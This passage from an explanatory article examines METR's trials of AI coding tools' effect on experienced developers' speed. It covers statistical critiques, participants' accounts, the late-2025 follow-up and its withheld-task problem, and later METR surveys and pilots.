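In the last row, a tool with no effect on speed appears to slow people down by 20%. Even a tool that cut the time for every task by 10% would appear to cause an 8% slowdown. The opposite habit, doing AI-allowed issues first, would make AI look better than it is.

In this example, the coin flip would still have caused the difference, but only by changing when developers worked on each issue. A developer who could use AI on every issue would have to work on some of them while tired anyway, so the slowdown would not carry over to ordinary work.

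More generally, Recht argues that the analysis needs each issue's time to depend only on its own condition, not on those of other issues. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, and call a violation interference. Cat Hicks, a psychologist who studies software teams, raises the same concern in a critique that *No Satisfaction* (2025) praised. For example, working with AI might change how a developer reads their own code on the next task. One participant told METR that Cursor had found a test function in the project that they hadn't known existed. A developer who learns of such a function on an AI-allowed issue still knows about it on the next AI-disallowed one, which makes AI look less useful than it was.

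Becker and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out bias from task order. No developer reported prioritising issues in a way that would cause this, but METR could not see everything else the developers were doing. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed issues checks for the effect of learning to use the tools, but not for tiredness.

Domenic Denicola, a participant who maintains the JavaScript project jsdom, has published a list of his 19 tasks in the order he did them. Seven of his nine AI-allowed tasks were among the first eleven, so he did not leave them until last. But if he got faster with practice, that order would have favoured the AI-disallowed tasks.

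Task order is unlikely to explain the whole result. With the 75/25 split in the table, tiredness would have to add about 42% to an issue's time to produce a 19% slowdown if AI had no effect, and most developers would have to order their issues the same way. But the lower end of METR's confidence interval is a 2% slowdown, which tiredness could produce by adding 4%. METR could have avoided most of the problem by revealing each issue's condition only when the developer was ready to start it, though this would have made the work less natural.

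### One effect for everyone

Recht also objects that the main regression has a single coefficient for AI, as if the tools changed everyone's times by the same percentage. Hicks adds that "AI allowed" covered more than one treatment. Some developers chatted with a model in a browser, while others let Cursor's agent edit their files. Developers used the agent on 55% of AI-allowed issues and Cursor's chat on 48%.

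Random assignment answers part of this criticism well. Suppose AI adds 40% to one developer's times and leaves another's unchanged, and both complete the same number of issues. Over many issues, the regression estimate would approach an increase of about 18%, the geometric average of the two effects. This is a legitimate average even though it describes neither developer. Random assignment does not solve the problem of interference, because Recht's complaint there is that the errors depend on choices developers made after the coin flip.

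Recht would have preferred METR to report only the means and standard deviations of the times in each condition. That would have made the slowdown look larger, because the raw averages differ by 34%, and it would not have removed any order effect.

Recht and Hicks also dislike calling the study a randomised controlled trial, because the same 16 people worked in both conditions and there was no separate control group. Hicks acknowledges that others find the term reasonable for a within-person design.

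### Blinding, scope and recruitment

Developers knew whether they could use AI on each issue, and no programming trial could hide this from them. They might have tried harder without AI, or experimented more with it. Denicola says the screen recordings kept him focused because he knew someone might watch them. If the recordings reduced the usual distractions, the trial measured unusually focused work both with and without AI.

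Hicks thinks METR's description of the study may have affected the developers' expectations. Its advertisement said the study aimed to measure speedup, which could suggest to participants that AI ought to help. Developers also gave their two forecasts side by side, with AI as the only difference, which encourages people to give two different numbers. After the trial, METR asked for one overall estimate instead of an estimate for each issue, and developers may have mostly remembered recent tasks.

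These criticisms apply more to the 24% saving developers expected and the 20% they reported than to the 19% slowdown. They are a reason for caution about the exact size of the misjudgement, but wording alone is unlikely to have made developers report a substantial saving if they thought AI was slowing them down. Hicks also points out that developers ranked the issues by length about as well when forecasting times with AI as without it (correlations of 0.64 and 0.59). Expecting help from AI did not make them worse at judging which tasks would be long.

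Developers may also have done more on each issue when they had AI. METR fixed the list of issues before randomising, but a description such as "improve the error messages" doesn't specify how much work to do. One developer told Becker and colleagues that without AI he probably wouldn't have put so much effort into getting the project's Python tooling right. Another used AI to make tedious changes that might not have seemed worthwhile otherwise. Others said the scope of their work did not change.

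If AI-allowed issues contained 19% more useful work, developers would have been just as productive with AI as without it. The trial did not directly measure useful work. Code review set the same minimum standard in both conditions, but developers could exceed it. As Hicks notes, taking longer can be good if it produces better software. The only evidence against this explanation is the smaller slowdown among developers who said they had expanded their issues.

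Another problem is that programmers who depend heavily on AI might refuse to join a study that bars them from using it on half of their tasks. No one raised this with METR during recruitment, but one participant later said they would be unlikely to join another such study for that reason.

The absence of heavy AI users would not bias the estimate for the 16 people who took part, but that estimate might not apply to experienced developers in general. If, for example, METR's participants represented four-fifths of such developers, and AI cut the task times of the missing fifth by 30%, the average effect across the whole group would be a slowdown of about 7%, not 19%.

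### What participants said

Denicola's project, jsdom, has just over a million lines of code and reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He had looked after it since 2012 and was its only active maintainer. He spent about 31 hours on METR's tasks, working at weekends in March and April 2025.

He was surprised by how badly the models fitted into an established project. When he asked for repetitive tests, they didn't follow conventions visible in neighbouring files, so he had to keep checking and correcting their work. They were also poor at turning web standards into code, because they tended to rely on imperfect recall of older versions. One model kept adding a constant that wasn't in the standard. He says working with AI was sometimes more engaging than working alone, but he doesn't think it was faster.

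Denicola wondered whether METR had been unlucky. One AI-allowed task that he expected to take 30 minutes took more than four hours, and another took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of one hour. By a rough calculation, if both had taken as long as he expected, the overall slowdown would have been about 16% instead of 19%. But removing only the AI-allowed overruns would be unfair, because some of his AI-disallowed tasks also ran over. Denicola concludes that the average over many tasks is more trustworthy than second-guessing individual ones.

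He also doubts that inexperience with Cursor explains the result, since he found its agent easy to learn. He thinks the better way to use such tools is to run several agents in parallel and review their work, which the trial was not set up to measure.

Another participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, calls it "quite plausible" that developers using early-2025 models were slower while believing they were faster. They feel that one of METR's descriptions did not fit them, and are more worried about people misinterpreting the trial than about the finding. They feel that AI is now speeding them up, but accept that the trial is a reason to be less sure.

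These accounts make the slowdown easier to believe because they describe specific ways the tools wasted time. They cannot show how large it was, since neither participant knows how long the same tasks would have taken in the other condition.

### The late-2025 experiment

METR's second trial used the same basic method as the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The 47 new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

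| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both groups in the second trial were faster with AI on average, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because developers left out some of the tasks on which AI helped most.

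By late 2025 many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out long programming tasks with little supervision. More of them refused to join the experiment if it meant doing half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

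Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on two of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves one hour out of ten, or 10%. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial will find no speedup, however carefully METR randomises the other eight. A larger sample would not help if developers kept withholding the tasks that AI speeds up.

The lower pay probably made this worse, since more people might have agreed to do a tedious task by hand for $150 an hour. But METR blames the problem mainly on developers' higher expectations of AI.

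METR found other problems that it considered less serious:

- Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were unusually hard, the remaining AI-disallowed tasks would be too easy, which would hide some of the speedup.
- Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it difficult to say how much time each task had taken.
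- Some said the quality of their work differed between the conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

The first of these would make AI look less helpful, but the other two could push the estimate either way. METR's view that the measured speedup is likely a lower bound therefore depends on the withheld tasks and missing developers affecting the estimate more than the timing errors and quality differences do. That seems reasonable, but METR has no data on the missing work. Based partly on conversations with participants, it thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

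### How the second trial bears on the first

The effect reversed sign in the second trial, but METR had deliberately let developers use newer tools, so the trial was not a replication of the first. Both results could be correct if the early-2025 tools slowed people down and the late-2025 tools sped them up.

All three intervals in the table include slowdowns between 2% and 9%, so each result alone is consistent with a constant effect in that range. Together, the results make a constant effect unlikely. A rough calculation that treats the three estimates as independent suggests that results at least this far apart would occur about 3% of the time if the true effect had never changed.

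Even so, the comparison cannot show what caused the difference between the two results. Better tools are the obvious candidate, and the tasks developers withheld would tend to hide part of their benefit. The new recruits' smaller and newer projects could also have contributed, since AI may have helped more on such projects even in early 2025. The ten returning developers are a closer comparison, but they chose to return and might have been slowed less than the other six in the first trial. In that case, 19% would be the wrong starting point for them.

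For these reasons, the second trial neither confirms nor refutes the 19% figure. It also doesn't resolve Recht's objection, because METR would have had to control the order of tasks to measure how much order matters.

Besides modelling individual developers, TFD fitted a simpler regression to all the data from the second trial and found a 6% speedup. Averaging METR's two estimates, weighted by their precision, also gives a 6% speedup. The interval runs from roughly a 16% speedup to a 5% slowdown, so the combined data do not clearly establish a speedup either.

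TFD then divided the tasks using the developers' forecasts. Tasks that developers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour had a 12% speedup, compared with 5% for the others. This fits METR's explanation, because developers often withheld tasks on which they expected to save a lot of time. The result is only suggestive, however, because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a bigger difference between the groups, and did not calculate how uncertain that difference was.

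TFD also roughly estimated what the trial might have missed. It assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that AI helped those about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data. This gave an overall speedup of 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup and did not offer the figure as a best guess. As the case of the developer with the 20-hour tasks suggests, the missing tasks could have had much larger speedups than any in the data, and no adjustment based on the submitted tasks can detect this.

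### Later measurements by METR

METR has since tried other ways of measuring AI's effect, which avoid some of the second trial's problems but introduce new ones. One METR researcher analysed records of work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026. METR (2026) estimated that AI made the tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. It described this as a soft upper bound on the real benefit, because people use agents on tasks that suit them, including some they would not otherwise have done.

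In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed gain of three times. The medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, when respondents were asked about the value of their work. Looking back to March 2025, when the first trial was under way, the median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. This does not directly contradict the trial, since the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time. METR also warns that people may overestimate their gains, and cites the first trial as a reason for doubt. It looked closely at seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value.

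METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. But everyone had AI, so the pilot doesn't measure the difference between working with AI and without it.

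METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also studied AI's effect, but on a whole company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This figure measures progress in AI development, which also depends on computing power and the choice of experiments, so it cannot be converted into a change in the time a programmer needs for a task.
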